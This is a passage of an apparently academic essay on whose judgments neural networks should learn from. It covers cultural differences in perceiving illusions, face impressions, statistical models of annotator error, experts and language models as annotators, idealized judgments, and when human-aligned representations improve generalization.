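The researchers suggest that exposure to right angles shapes what people see. The town's results only partly fit this explanation. Its residents found the rectangles more often than the villagers did, but 86% of them still saw circles first, making them much closer to the villagers than to the Americans and British. The right angles in the town may have too little influence, exposure may matter mostly in childhood, or something else may separate the groups.

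Experience with pictures is one possible explanation. *Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults* (Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues, 2014) used photographs reduced to pure black and white. A cue that makes such an image recognizable to American adults often failed to help the Pirahã, Amazonian hunter-gatherers who had seen few modern pictures. The Coffer figure is also an artificial pattern on a flat surface, so familiarity with printed images could affect how people see it.

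In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested the same three kinds of groups on several more illusions. They report large differences between the groups and present them as a reply to Amir and Firestone. But the two positions can be reconciled, because the Müller-Lyer illusion can have causes that all people share, while experience determines which shapes people notice first in an ambiguous pattern.

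For a network, the Coffer result is a nearly pure example of the two-group problem. If half the training answers come from each group, the network learns to answer "rectangles" about 50% of the time. Its divergence is zero from the pooled answers, but 0.55 from the American and British answers and 0.53 from the villagers'. If 90% of the training answers come from the United States and Britain, the divergence falls to 0.06 for the Americans and British and rises to 1.85 for the villagers. The 50% answer also looks like uncertainty, although almost everyone in both groups gave a predictable response.

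Leaving out human judgments may not remove the problem. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* points out that training images also come mostly from cities, so a network might favor rectangles because of those images alone.

### Shared impressions and private taste

Most of the variation in how people judge faces lies between individuals. *Face evaluation* (Todorov, Oh and colleagues) reviews studies in which people rated the same faces twice, which separates lasting personal differences (aᵢ in the formula) from noise. Shared views of which faces looked trustworthy accounted for less than 10% of the stable variation in trustworthiness ratings. The rest came from some people giving higher ratings overall and from different people trusting different faces. Raters mostly agreed only on simpler judgments, such as age and masculinity.

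Yet average ratings of trustworthiness agree closely around the world. Across 11 world regions, the correlations between regional averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. Averaging explains how both findings can be true. Suppose that 10% of the variation in how a person rates different faces is shared and 90% is private. The correlation between the averages of two separate groups of n people is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n)

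This gives 0.10 for two individuals, 0.77 for two groups of 30 and 0.92 for two groups of 100. Averaging cancels out the private part of each person's ratings, so the result looks like a consensus. Even a model that predicts the average perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.1, or about 0.32, with a typical individual's ratings.

Todorov and colleagues describe models fitted to individual people. A person's own model predicted their trustworthiness ratings of new faces better than other people's models did, but for masculinity, other people's models worked just as well.

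People also differ in how strongly they see illusions. *Individual differences in the perception of visual illusions are stable across eyes* reports that these differences persist over time and across measurement methods. But susceptibility to one illusion correlates only weakly with susceptibility to another. *Consistently Inconsistent Perceptual Illusions in Nonhuman Primates* describes a study of 490 people and 26 illusions in which people with better spatial ability saw some illusions more strongly and others more weakly. A single number therefore can't summarize how susceptible a person is to illusions.

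### Who supplied the judgments

The common datasets cover only a narrow part of this variety. The 4,157 raters behind One Million Impressions came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 2,935 of them (71%) described themselves as White, 458 as Black and 12 as Middle Eastern. Peterson and colleagues say that their model predicts the impressions of a mostly White, North American population, and they warn that this matters especially for social judgments. Black people were also underrepresented among the generated faces.

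The participants behind THINGS and CIFAR-10H also came from Mechanical Turk, where most workers live in the United States. The training targets of AligNet and CIFAR-10H do not record who gave which answer. A high noise ceiling on such data does not show whether a Himba villager would agree with these participants.

### Whose impressions do AI models have?

*Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI* (Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with people from the 11 world regions. The models rated 120 faces on 13 traits, following the same instructions as the human participants. The researchers then used principal component analysis to find which traits rise and fall together. In people's ratings, the first component is roughly how good or bad a face looks, and the second is how dominant it looks.

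To compare a model with a region, they calculated

φ = Σ xₖyₖ / √(Σ xₖ² · Σ yₖ²)

where xₖ and yₖ are the weights of trait k in the model's component and the region's. A value of 1 means that the weights have the same pattern. For GPT-4 Turbo, φ was 0.97 or 0.98 with every region on the first component. On the second, it ranged from 0.65 for Asia to 0.79 for Eastern Europe, with 0.76 for the United States and Canada. The paper classes all the values for the second component as "not similar".

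These figures don't show whose impressions the models share. Reassigning each set of 13 ratings to a different face would leave the components unchanged, so a model could score 1 even if the faces it rated as trustworthy were entirely different from the ones people in that region trusted. The regional figures also need checking, because the paper gives identical values for Claude and Gemini in all 22 comparisons, although the two models weighted the traits differently. A better test would correlate each model's ratings of the individual faces with each region's averages.

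### The price of each choice

A pooled average is the cheapest target and has the least noise, but it favors whichever group supplied the most answers. Training one model per group avoids this at the cost of having fewer judges for each model. Suppose that two equal groups differ by D on average, that judges within a group have variance σ², and that there are N judges in all. As an estimate of one group's view, the pooled average has an expected squared error of

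(D/2)² + σ²/N

while the group's own average has an error of 2σ²/N. With 100 judges and a standard deviation of 20 mm, the separate average has an error of 8 mm². The pooled average has an error of 104 mm² if the groups differ by 20 mm, but only 5 mm² if they differ by 2 mm. Separate models are therefore worth having only when the groups differ by enough, in this case by more than 4 mm.

For a small group, neither the group's own average nor the pooled average is accurate. If only 5 of the 100 judges belong to a group that differs from the rest by 20 mm, the group's own average has a squared error of 80 mm² and the pooled average has a squared error of 365 mm². Reweighting the existing answers can't fix this, so the researchers would have to recruit more people from that group.

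Researchers also have to choose how to group people, and culture is only one option. *Cognitive Alignment Deciphered* (Zhou, 2026) compared language models with separate profiles of younger and older adults, although the two profiles together are based on only 110 people. Most of the variation in judgments of trustworthiness is specific to individuals, so even well-chosen groups would miss it.

Another option is to train on the distribution of answers across people. This preserves minority views, but the distribution is usually recorded separately for each question, so it doesn't show which answers came from the same person. Suppose that two equal groups give opposite answers to five questions. A network that samples each answer separately from the overall proportions would match one of the groups on all five questions only 2 times in 32, or about 6% of the time, and would otherwise mix the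 views of both. Keeping each person's answers together avoids this but requires many answers per person.

A personal model needs even more data. Suppose people's lasting differences from their group average have a standard deviation of 10 mm, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 20 mm. Predicting the group average for everyone then gives a mean squared error of 100 mm². Combining that average with four of the person's own answers, weighted by reliability as in the height example, reduces the error to 50 mm², and 16 answers reduce it to 20 mm². Because illusions correlate so weakly, the person would have to give new answers for each illusion. A personal model also reproduces the person's own mistakes, including any stereotypes.

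Whether national or personal models are more worth building depends on whether people differ mostly between groups or within them. Knowing a person's group is almost enough to predict what they see in the Coffer figure, but it helps little in predicting which faces they find trustworthy. To find out where judgments of object similarity fall, researchers could give people in several countries the same odd-one-out triplets twice. If people repeated their own choice 80% of the time, but agreed with others from their country 65% of the time and with people from other countries 62% of the time, personal models would be more promising than national ones.

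### When disagreement reveals an error

If a question has a correct answer, people who disagree can't all be right. When one group sees a line as 120 mm and another sees it as 100 mm, at least one group is wrong by 10 mm or more, whatever the true length. Researchers need a ruler, or judges with a proven record, to find out which. But they can use the disagreement to decide where to measure, which they couldn't do if they had only asked people who see the line the same way.

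Disagreement also limits how accurate individuals can be. If only 10% of the variation in trustworthiness ratings is shared, the average correlation between a person's ratings and actual honesty can't exceed 0.32, even if the shared part tracks honesty perfectly. The rest differs from rater to rater, so it can't all track the same fact. But if people are asked which person they would like to sit next to, judging by faces, this private variation is a matter of taste, and a network that averages it away loses real information about their preferences.

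Whether an answer about the Coffer figure is wrong depends on the question. Someone who sees circles first and someone who sees rectangles first have both described the picture correctly. But the 81% of Americans and Britons who found only rectangles would be wrong about whether the picture contains any circles, and the 48% of villagers who found only circles would be wrong about whether it contains any rectangles. Each group can correct the other. A majority vote among the Americans and Britons would miss the circles, and one among the villagers would only just include the rectangles.

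Two groups can also disagree because each has adapted well to its own surroundings. Suppose the height observers from the earlier example live in two populations, one averaging 170 cm and the other 180 cm. After the same noisy measurement of 170 cm, the best estimate is 170 cm in the first population and 175 cm in the second. But a network that learned from the second group and then judged people in the first would overestimate their heights by 5 cm on average, and its average squared error would be 75 cm² instead of 50 cm².

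## Corrected, expert and idealized judgments as the training target

After choosing whom to ask, researchers must also decide what a network should learn from the answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues leave it to future work to find out how networks can learn from human knowledge without adopting human imperfections. Researchers could correct the answers statistically, ask better questions, turn to experts, copy only part of the structure in human judgments, or aim for what people would say if they knew more and thought longer. Each option requires knowledge that the raw answers don't contain.

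### Estimating error rates without the right answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of several observers when nobody knows the right answers. They had patient records in mind, but the method works for any labels. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the manual of a statistical programming language, sets out the model in full. It gives the answers to item i the probability

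p(yᵢ) = Σₖ πₖ · Πⱼ θⱼₖ(yᵢⱼ)

where πₖ is the share of items in category k, and θⱼₖ(y) is the probability that annotator j answers y when the true category is k. An algorithm alternates between two steps until the results stop changing. It estimates each item's category from the current error rates, then re-estimates the error rates from those categories. Multiplying the annotators' probabilities assumes that, among items of the same true category, their errors are independent.

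With two categories and three annotators, a shortcut makes the logic visible. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, code the answers as +1 and −1 and rescale accuracy so that a is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for someone who guesses. If errors are independent, the average product of two annotators' answers is

E[vᵢvⱼ] = aᵢaⱼ

The left side depends only on how often the two agree, which researchers can count. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem label sea animals as mammals or fish, and each is equally accurate on both categories.

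| Pair | Agreement | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 77% | 0.54 |
| Ana and Cem | 68% | 0.36 |
| Ben and Cem | 62% | 0.24 |

Ana's a is then √(0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24) = 0.9, which corresponds to an accuracy of 95%. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cem. If Ana says "mammal" and the other two say "fish", the majority vote is "fish", but the probability of a mammal is 67% if the two categories are equally common. Weighting the votes according to each annotator's accuracy gives the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the majority vote. Adding annotators reduces independent error further. Cem is wrong on 30% of the pictures, but the majority vote of 25 equally accurate annotators is wrong on only about 2%.

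The three equations would also hold if the annotators had accuracies of 5%, 20% and 30% and every true label were reversed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that the annotators' answers can't rule this out, so researchers have to assume that some particular annotator is informative.

### Errors that annotators share

Suppose that 10% of the pictures show whales and that all three annotators believe whales are fish. Their answers are the same as they would be if whales were fish, so the agreement rates don't change and the model still estimates their accuracies at 95%, 80% and 70%. Measured against biology, the accuracies are 86%, 74% and 66%. The model has recovered the category that the annotators believe in, and nothing in their answers distinguishes it from the correct one.

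An error that only some annotators share can be even more misleading. Suppose Ben and Cem are each right 70% of the time but always give the same answer, perhaps because they learned from the same book. Ana is right 95% of the time and agrees with each of them on 68% of the pictures. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for Ben and Cem and 68% for Ana. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), which derives similar formulas for three medical tests, warns that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

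Researchers can try to model the dependence instead. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that methods that assume independence can keep making errors however many judges are added, even if each judge is better than chance. In the same cases, a method that is given the way the judges' errors depend on one another can approach perfect accuracy. It uses patterns such as judges agreeing more strongly on one category than on the other. The whale error leaves no such pattern, because the annotators treat whales just like fish.

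Asking more people to check a label has the same weakness. Suppose a checker approves a correct label 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. Each approval then triples the odds that the label is correct, so five approvals turn even odds into 243 to 1. But if a shared bias leads checkers to also approve the wrong label 90% of the time, their approvals carry no information, so the odds should stay even. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method which assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label under such a bias. They also find conditions under which asking for a fresh label helps more than another check. A fresh label might help when checkers go along with whatever label is proposed, but someone who believes whales are fish would write "fish" even without seeing a proposed label.

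Detecting the whale error therefore requires some verified answers. If an error affects 10% of the labels, 22 random checks have a 90% chance of including at least one wrong label. If it affects 1%, reaching the same chance takes 230 checks. Targeted checks require fewer verified answers, but researchers must first suspect where people go wrong.

The statistical model also assumes that each item has one correct answer. If people legitimately see different things, as with the circles and rectangles of the Coffer illusion, the model will treat one group's view as error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a test of whether a set of labels is consistent with a single truth or with lasting differences between people. The result helps researchers decide whether to combine the labels.

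### Asking better questions

If researchers know what causes an error, a better question can prevent it, even when no later calculation could remove it. More time helps when people stop thinking too early, as in the bus experiment, where participants moved further from their first guess when there was no penalty for taking longer. More time doesn't help when annotators lack the relevant knowledge, such as the fact that whales are mammals.

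Researchers can avoid errors in people's length estimates by measuring the lines with a ruler. If measuring every line is impractical, they could measure 20, find that people overestimate them by 5 mm on average, and subtract 5 mm from all other estimates. This works only if the error is the same for every line. In the Müller-Lyer example, the errors of +5 and −5 mm average to zero, so subtracting the average would change nothing.

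When researchers know the direction of a bias, they can ask the same question in two ways that push the answers in opposite directions, then average them. If people estimate a 100 mm line at 105 mm with outward fins and 95 mm with arrowheads, the average is 100 mm. If the errors were +5 and −3 mm, the average would still be 1 mm too high. Huang's test of language models used the same idea, listing "yes" first in half of the prompts and last in the others.

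Sometimes asking the question differently avoids the bias. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983 that people made far fewer conjunction errors when asked how many of 100 people fit each description. In similarity tasks, researchers could specify the relation they want. Asking "Which of these is least closely related to the others by ancestry?" should produce fewer pairings of dogs with bones than an open request for the odd one out, although people can answer only as well as their knowledge of biology allows.

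Deliberation can supply missing knowledge. One person who knows that slow worms have eyelids can point them out in the photograph and correct four people who had answered "snake". But four confident people can also talk the fifth out of the right answer. After a discussion, the five answers are no longer independent, so Dawid and Skene's model would give their agreement too much weight. Researchers who want to use both methods should record everyone's answer before the discussion starts.

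### Experts

Experts know facts that most annotators don't. A marine biologist, for example, would not call a whale a fish. But experts in the same subject can organize it differently. In a 1997 study, Douglas Medin and colleagues asked taxonomists, landscape workers and park maintenance workers from the Chicago area to sort trees into groups. The taxonomists and maintenance workers gave different weight to the trees' physical features, while the landscape workers sorted by how people use the trees.

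All three groups knew trees well, so ignorance probably doesn't explain their differences. Someone choosing trees for a narrow street has good reason to sort them as the landscapers did. The study also found that the landscapers didn't rely on their own categories when they reasoned about which properties trees share. If a network learned those categories and generalized a biological property within each one, it would make inferences that the landscapers would not.

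Experience can also change which members of a category seem most typical. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees by how good an example of a tree each one was. The two groups' ratings differed in structure, and neither group's best examples were simply the most average trees. A network that represents a category by the average of its members would therefore miss part of what either group considers typical.

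Expert judgments may even contain more thematic associations than those of novices. Alejandro López and colleagues compared Michigan students with Itza' Maya farmers in Guatemala, who knew more about mammals. The farmers relied on ecological relations as well as kinship when they reasoned about mammals. Ecological relations help predict which animals will catch the same disease, but they would mislead a network meant to learn biological classification.

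Training can also narrow what experts notice. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched for small nodules in lung CT scans. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. If a network learned from the radiologists' reports, 83% of its labels for this scan would omit the gorilla.

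A gorilla has no medical importance, and the experiment doesn't show that other people would have done better. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews five such studies in radiology, and some used medically important findings, such as a large breast mass. The radiologists in the gorilla study were looking for nodules, so the failure depends partly on the task. Asking them to report anything unusual might reduce it, and so might combining their labels with those of readers who had a different task.

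### Language models as annotators

For some questions about people, language models are more accurate than a human annotator. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked people and models what share of a group would find a comment toxic. At least 50 members of the group had given their own opinion on each of the 120 comments, and the average of these opinions served as the correct answer.

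A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than one from a single person, whether the question concerned women, men or non-binary people. People did worse when they estimated the opinions of a gender other than their own, especially when women estimated men's opinions, while the model's accuracy changed little. Amin and colleagues explain such results by splitting the expected squared error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

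μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here μ is the average error, V is the variance of the estimates and γ is the correlation between their errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. People's estimates vary a lot, so one person's estimate is unreliable. A model's estimates vary little, which gives it an advantage when k is small if its average error is also small.

One model estimate was about as accurate as the average opinion of three to five group members, but an average of so few opinions is imprecise. If half the group finds a comment toxic, the average of four yes-or-no opinions has an expected squared error of 0.25/4, or 0.0625, which corresponds to a typical error of 25 percentage points.

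The models also did worse where human annotators are hardest to find. In DICES, a collection of conversations, one model's error grew as the group became more specific and was generally larger for less common racial groups. People were better than most models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's opinions of a particular comment would differ. Turning on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates worse, apparently because the model checked whether the comment met a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would object.

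Models can also bring stereotypes into the labels. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) covers more than four million judgments from 19 models. One experiment changed only the name in short biographical texts. With a Black name instead of a White one, 18 of the 19 models rated the person as more aggressive, and 18 rated the person as less self-disciplined. On average, the share of "yes" answers rose by 1.2 percentage points for aggression and fell by 6 points for self-discipline. Most name effects were small, and only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

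Dialect had much larger effects. When the same content appeared in African American English instead of Standard American English, the share of texts the models called professional in tone fell by 77 percentage points, and the share they called toxic rose by 9 points. The experiment had no human annotators, so it can't show whether the models are more biased than the people they would replace. All 19 models rated the dialect less professional in tone, so using several models as independent annotators would make the biased label look better supported.

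### Copying only part of the human structure

Researchers can also leave the human judgments unchanged and control which parts of them influence the network. Muttenthaler and colleagues designed the gLocal transform to change how a network arranges broad categories while keeping its finer distinctions, such as those between dog breeds. In one CLIP network, unrestricted alignment reduced average accuracy after learning from five examples per class from 53.1% to 41.2%, whereas gLocal raised it to 55.0%. Both versions agreed with human THINGS choices 59.9% of the time, so keeping the finer distinctions did not reduce measured agreement.

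This method selects structure by scale, not correctness, so it retains broad human tendencies. For example, the transform moved food and drink closer together, which is reasonable in the context of a kitchen but partly reflects a thematic association.

Another option is to give the network one chosen preference, such as relying on shape more than texture. Geirhos and colleagues did this without similarity judgments by repainting ImageNet photographs in the styles of paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object. A preference for shape would probably help separate lizards from mottled leaves, but it would also strengthen the whale error, since whales are shaped like sharks. To choose well, researchers need to know which tasks the network will be used for.

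If researchers know which direction in the network's vectors carries a specific bias, they can subtract each vector's component along it, much as Peterson and colleagues removed femininity from the direction for trustworthiness. But the bias can return through correlated features. Suppose raters give members of group A 60 points and members of group B 40, solely because of their group. The network has a coordinate g, which is 1 for group A and −1 for group B, and a coordinate h for neighborhood, which matches g for 90% of people. If researchers delete g and train a new output layer on the same ratings, the best prediction from h is 50 + 8h. Group A then averages 56.4 points and group B 43.6, so 12.8 points of the 20-point gap remain. Deleting h too would close the gap, but it would also discard legitimate information, such as how far someone would have to travel to work. Correcting the ratings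 would address the cause, if researchers know what the ratings should have been.

Törnberg's results on hiring may be an example of this problem. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 percentage points on average, but rated writers of African American English as less hireable, by 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that developers trained the models to avoid discrimination by name, which auditors can easily test, and left the dialect bias in place. The study didn't compare models before and after that training, and a model may penalize a dialect for reasons other than race. Whatever the cause, an audit that only swapped names would have missed the penalty.

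### What people would conclude under better conditions

The most ambitious target is an idealized judgment, which nobody has yet made. Philosophers developed the idea mainly for ethics. In Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory of 1952, whether an act is right depends on how an impartial observer would react if they knew all the non-moral facts and could vividly imagine them. In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, people start with their considered judgments and look for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less convincing, until the two fit together. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, where those wishes agree.

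Idealizing human judgments adds little where an independent standard exists. A fully informed judge would call a whale a mammal, but only because it is one, and we can get the same answer more easily from a zoology book. Idealization matters for questions without such a standard, such as how similar two things are or whether a preference is worth satisfying.

For these questions, "more information and reflection" doesn't specify a single answer. The tree experts had far more information than most people and still sorted trees differently from one another, because they had different purposes. An idealized judge of similarity would also need a purpose, which the idealization doesn't supply. David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a related objection in the 1990s. They doubted that one person could fully appreciate everything relevant to a choice between lives, since some experiences change how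 a person responds to other experiences.

The order of reflection can matter too. Suppose someone believes that animals with the same body plan belong together, that whales and sharks have the same body plan, and that whales don't belong with sharks. These beliefs conflict, but giving up any one of them restores consistency. Reflective equilibrium allows any of these revisions, and the person's choice may depend on which belief they question first.

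Researchers also cannot simply extend a trend. Suppose that 60% of people give a certain answer after one round of reflection, 40% after two and 30% after three. The formula 120/(n + 1), where n is the number of rounds, fits all three figures exactly and predicts that the percentage will fall toward zero. The formula 20 + 40 × (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ also fits them exactly, but it predicts that the percentage will level off near 20%.

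Someone therefore has to decide who reflects, what they read, when they stop and what happens if they still disagree. A designer could, even unintentionally, pick the procedure that favors their own views. One safeguard is to test procedures on questions with known answers. If an hour with reference books raises people's accuracy from 60% to 95%, that is a good reason to trust the procedure on similar factual questions that nobody can check yet. It is a much weaker reason to trust it on how to weigh a stranger's interests against a friend's, because there are no agreed answers to test it against.

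## Human judgment as the standard for correct generalization

Human judgments contain errors even after correction, but a network trained without human judgments also makes errors. People are a good standard if they are more accurate than that network on cases the training data don't settle.

### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose photographs differ in three yes-or-no features: whether the object is a cup, whether it is red and whether it stands on a table. There are then eight kinds of photograph, and a rule can label each kind "yes" or "no", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the training set contains only red cups on tables, labeled "yes", and white plates on shelves, labeled "no", then 2⁶ = 64 rules fit every example. Of these, 32 label a white cup on a shelf "yes" and 32 label it "no". More photographs of the same two kinds wouldn't rule out any of the 64.

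A network's design and earlier training favor some of these rules over others, and the favored rules determine its default answer. A network that relies heavily on color would reject the white cup. A person would accept it, because someone who separates cups from plates probably doesn't care about their color. People often know which rule was meant because they share the purposes of whoever chose the labels.

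Shared purposes don't help when the labels record a fact that people get wrong. Suppose a network learns which insects sting from photographs of wasps, which are striped and have four wings, and houseflies, which are plain and have two. "Striped insects sting" and "four-winged insects sting" both fit the data, but the two rules give different answers for hoverflies, which are striped, have two wings and can't sting. Many people mistake hoverflies for wasps, so a network trained on their similarity judgments would probably rely on stripes and make the same mistake. A network that happened to rely on the number of wings would get hoverflies right, but it would wrongly predict that butterflies sting, because they also have four wings.

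### When copying people pays

Let u be the share of cases that the data leave open, h the share of those cases that people get right, and m the share that the network's default gets right. If the other cases come out the same either way, copying people changes overall accuracy by

u(h − m)

A human reference therefore raises accuracy if h is greater than m. But accuracy can fall on some cases even when the average rises. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 insects, and the training data determine the answer for 700 of them. The other 300 are 250 ordinary insects and 50 look-alikes such as hoverflies.

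| | Default network | Network that copies people |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 700 settled cases | 0 | 0 |
| Errors on 250 ordinary open cases | 100 | 10 |
| Errors on 50 look-alikes | 20 | 45 |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 94.5% |
| Share of all errors that are on look-alikes | 17% | 82% |

People are right on 82% of the open cases and the default on 60%, so copying people raises overall accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. But it also more than doubles the errors on look-alikes, and a human reviewer is likely to miss those errors too. Copying people would lower overall accuracy if look-alikes made up more than about 42% of the open cases, as they might in a garden full of hoverflies.

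The formula also weights all errors equally. Mistaking a hoverfly for a wasp does little harm, but the opposite mistake can get someone stung, so the stripe rule may still suit a cautious gardener.

To apply the formula, researchers need h and m for the open cases, not for test images in general. They can look for open cases by training several networks that fit the data equally well and finding new items on which the networks disagree. They can then verify the answers to a sample of these items. It is best to do this before alignment training, because fitting networks to human choices makes them much more alike, as *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found for the THINGS objects.

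### Gains and losses on image tasks

AligNet's results mostly support using human judgment as the standard. It improved 32 of 40 one-shot comparisons and raised accuracy on all four BREEDS benchmarks. These benchmarks test whether a classifier trained on some members of a category, such as Dalmatians and schnauzers, can recognize others, such as poodles. The training examples alone don't determine whether "dog" includes poodles.

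Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people handle better. But Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't test the networks on a collection of images that people get wrong and networks get right.

Human judgments account for only part of the one-shot improvement. Most of it also appeared with the control teacher, which had never received the human choices. The human-aligned teacher added a small but statistically significant further gain.

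Networks with a better default had less to gain. SigLIP2, which is newer and stronger than most of the other networks, still improved on most one-shot and BREEDS tests, but the effect on variants of ImageNet was negligible or negative. This may be because the benefit shrinks as m rises, as the formula predicts. The teacher was also built on the older SigLIP, so SigLIP2 may have picked up the teacher's limitations.

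Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, which used human judgments about 20,000 triplets of synthetic images. The images in a triplet showed roughly the same content but differed in features such as pose, layout, color and number of objects, and the dataset kept only triplets on which all raters agreed. Training on these judgments reduced counting errors in 35 of 36 comparisons. It improved image segmentation (dividing a picture into objects and regions) in 16 of 20 and depth estimates in 27 of 36. It also helped all six tested networks match a customer's photograph of a garment to the same item in a shop's catalogue. The best network put a correct match first 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5%.

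However, all six networks got worse at classifying pet breeds and flower species. OpenCLIP's accuracy on pets, for example, fell from 90.4% to 83.7%. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that training on visual similarity hurts when similar-looking images belong to different categories. Two dogs of different breeds in the same pose may look alike to people, but the classifier has to tell them apart. The benefit for finding garments also shrank after about 1,000 training steps, though the networks remained better than the originals.

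AligNet had the opposite effect on the same collection of pets. It made DINOv2's one-shot accuracy 2.7 times as high, whereas training on visual similarity lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 95.9% to 89.7%. AligNet used human judgments mostly about what things are, while the other study used judgments about how they look. The AligNet classifier also received only one labeled pet per breed, while the other received a full training set. A human reference can help with one labeled example but interfere when there are enough examples to learn the breeds directly. Either difference could explain the opposite results.

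*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) reports that training a vision transformer on where people look left its accuracy unchanged, while a similar procedure cut the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from 80.3% to 68.7%. ResNet-50's attention also became less human-like, with its correlation to human gaze falling from 0.39 to 0.11. The loss of accuracy therefore came from a failed attempt at alignment and doesn't show how successful alignment would have affected accuracy.

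### Why networks unlike people can also learn quickly

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, argue that a network's ability to learn from few examples has a U-shaped relation to how human-like its representations are, with moderately human-like networks performing worse than those that are either more or less human-like.

In their model, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the dog than to the chair?" Each answer lets the student rule out part of its own representation space. If the two represent objects differently, some answers are wrong from the student's point of view. Let ε be the probability of that. Information theory treats this as a noisy channel that flips a share ε of the bits sent through it. Each answer then conveys at most

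C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information, and the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to 1/C.

| Disagreement between teacher and student (ε) | Information per answer (bits) | Answers needed per useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 80% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 1.4 |

If the student disagrees with the teacher 50% of the time, the teacher's answers are useless to it. At 80%, the student can reverse every answer and be right 80% of the time, so it learns as quickly as a student who disagrees only 20% of the time.

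To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image classifiers with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. They measured how human-like each network was by its correlation with the human ratings. The table shows the average accuracy of the five most human-like networks, the five closest to average and the five least human-like.

| Test images | Most human-like | Average | Least human-like |
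|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, photographs that mislead networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The same pattern held when networks learned new categories from a few examples. How far a network's human-likeness was from the average predicted about 20% of the variation in one-shot accuracy on everyday objects, less on pictures of clothing, and least on handwritten digits.

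These results show a U shape but only weakly support the explanation. The theory puts the bottom of the U at 50% disagreement with people, but the test measured how far each network was from the average of the 491 networks. If the average network disagreed with people on 35% of questions and the least human-like network on 45%, the theory would predict that the least human-like network did worst.

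Particular networks may account for much of the pattern. The sample included four BEiT networks, enough to make up most of a group of five, and all four had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. At the high-alignment end, training on a larger version of ImageNet raised both alignment and few-shot accuracy, so some of the success of human-like networks may come from more data.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that making a network more human-like could hurt it if it ends up only moderately aligned. Comparing different networks can't establish this, and AligNet didn't test it. Its largest ImageNet classifier went from 34.8% agreement on THINGS, near chance, to 60.8%, close to the noise ceiling, and gained an average of 8.3 points when learning from ten examples per class. Testing the network at several points during the alignment training would show whether performance dips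 before it recovers. Until someone does that, the safest conclusion is that a low alignment score doesn't mean that a network generalizes badly.

### Goals that people define

When someone asks for pictures of cups, the way people use the word determines what counts as a cup, so no measurement could show that everybody is wrong. For such goals, h is close to 1 by definition, and no default can do better. Most image benchmarks, including BREEDS, test categories that people defined, which is one reason a human reference does well on them.

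Even when human judgment is the standard for correct generalization, researchers can train a network on the wrong judgment. For example, people may judge penguins to be similar to seals, and a network trained on those similarity choices could leave penguins out of a search for birds, although the same people would have included them. Similarity also depends on context, as Born and colleagues showed with the deer, so a fixed average of many people's choices may not match what one person wants at the moment.

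People also intend many words to follow the facts. Someone who asks for pictures of mammals and gets no whales wouldn't accept the excuse that most people group whales with fish. Although people choose the category in that request, biology determines which animals belong in it.

### Questions with an independent answer

A length or a diagnosis has a correct answer whatever people think, but human judgment can be the better guide when measurements are scarce. In the earlier line example, the average of many people's estimates was 5 mm too high, a squared error of 25 mm². Suppose an instrument is unbiased, but its readings have a standard deviation of 20 mm. The average of n readings has an expected squared error of 400/n mm². People's average is therefore more accurate than the instrument's for up to 15 readings, equally accurate at 16, and less accurate beyond that. Human judgments are a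 reasonable starting point as long as verified answers can override them.

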